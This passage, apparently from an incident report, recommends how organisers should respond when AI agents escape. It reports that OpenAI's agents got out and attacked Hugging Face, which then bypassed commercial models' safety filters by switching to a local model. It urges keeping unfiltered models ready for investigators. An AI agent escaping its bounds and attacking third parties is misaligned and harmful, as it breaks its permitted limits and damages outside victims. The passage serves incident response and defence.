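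Finally, the organisers should decide in advance whom to notify if an agent gets out, and prepare to send the victim the agent's logs. OpenAI didn't tell Hugging Face that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the main attack had ended, because it hadn't known before then. Hugging Face had meanwhile tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A developer whose agents have attacked someone could offer the victim's investigators access to a model without those filters, and any company that might be a target should have one ready.
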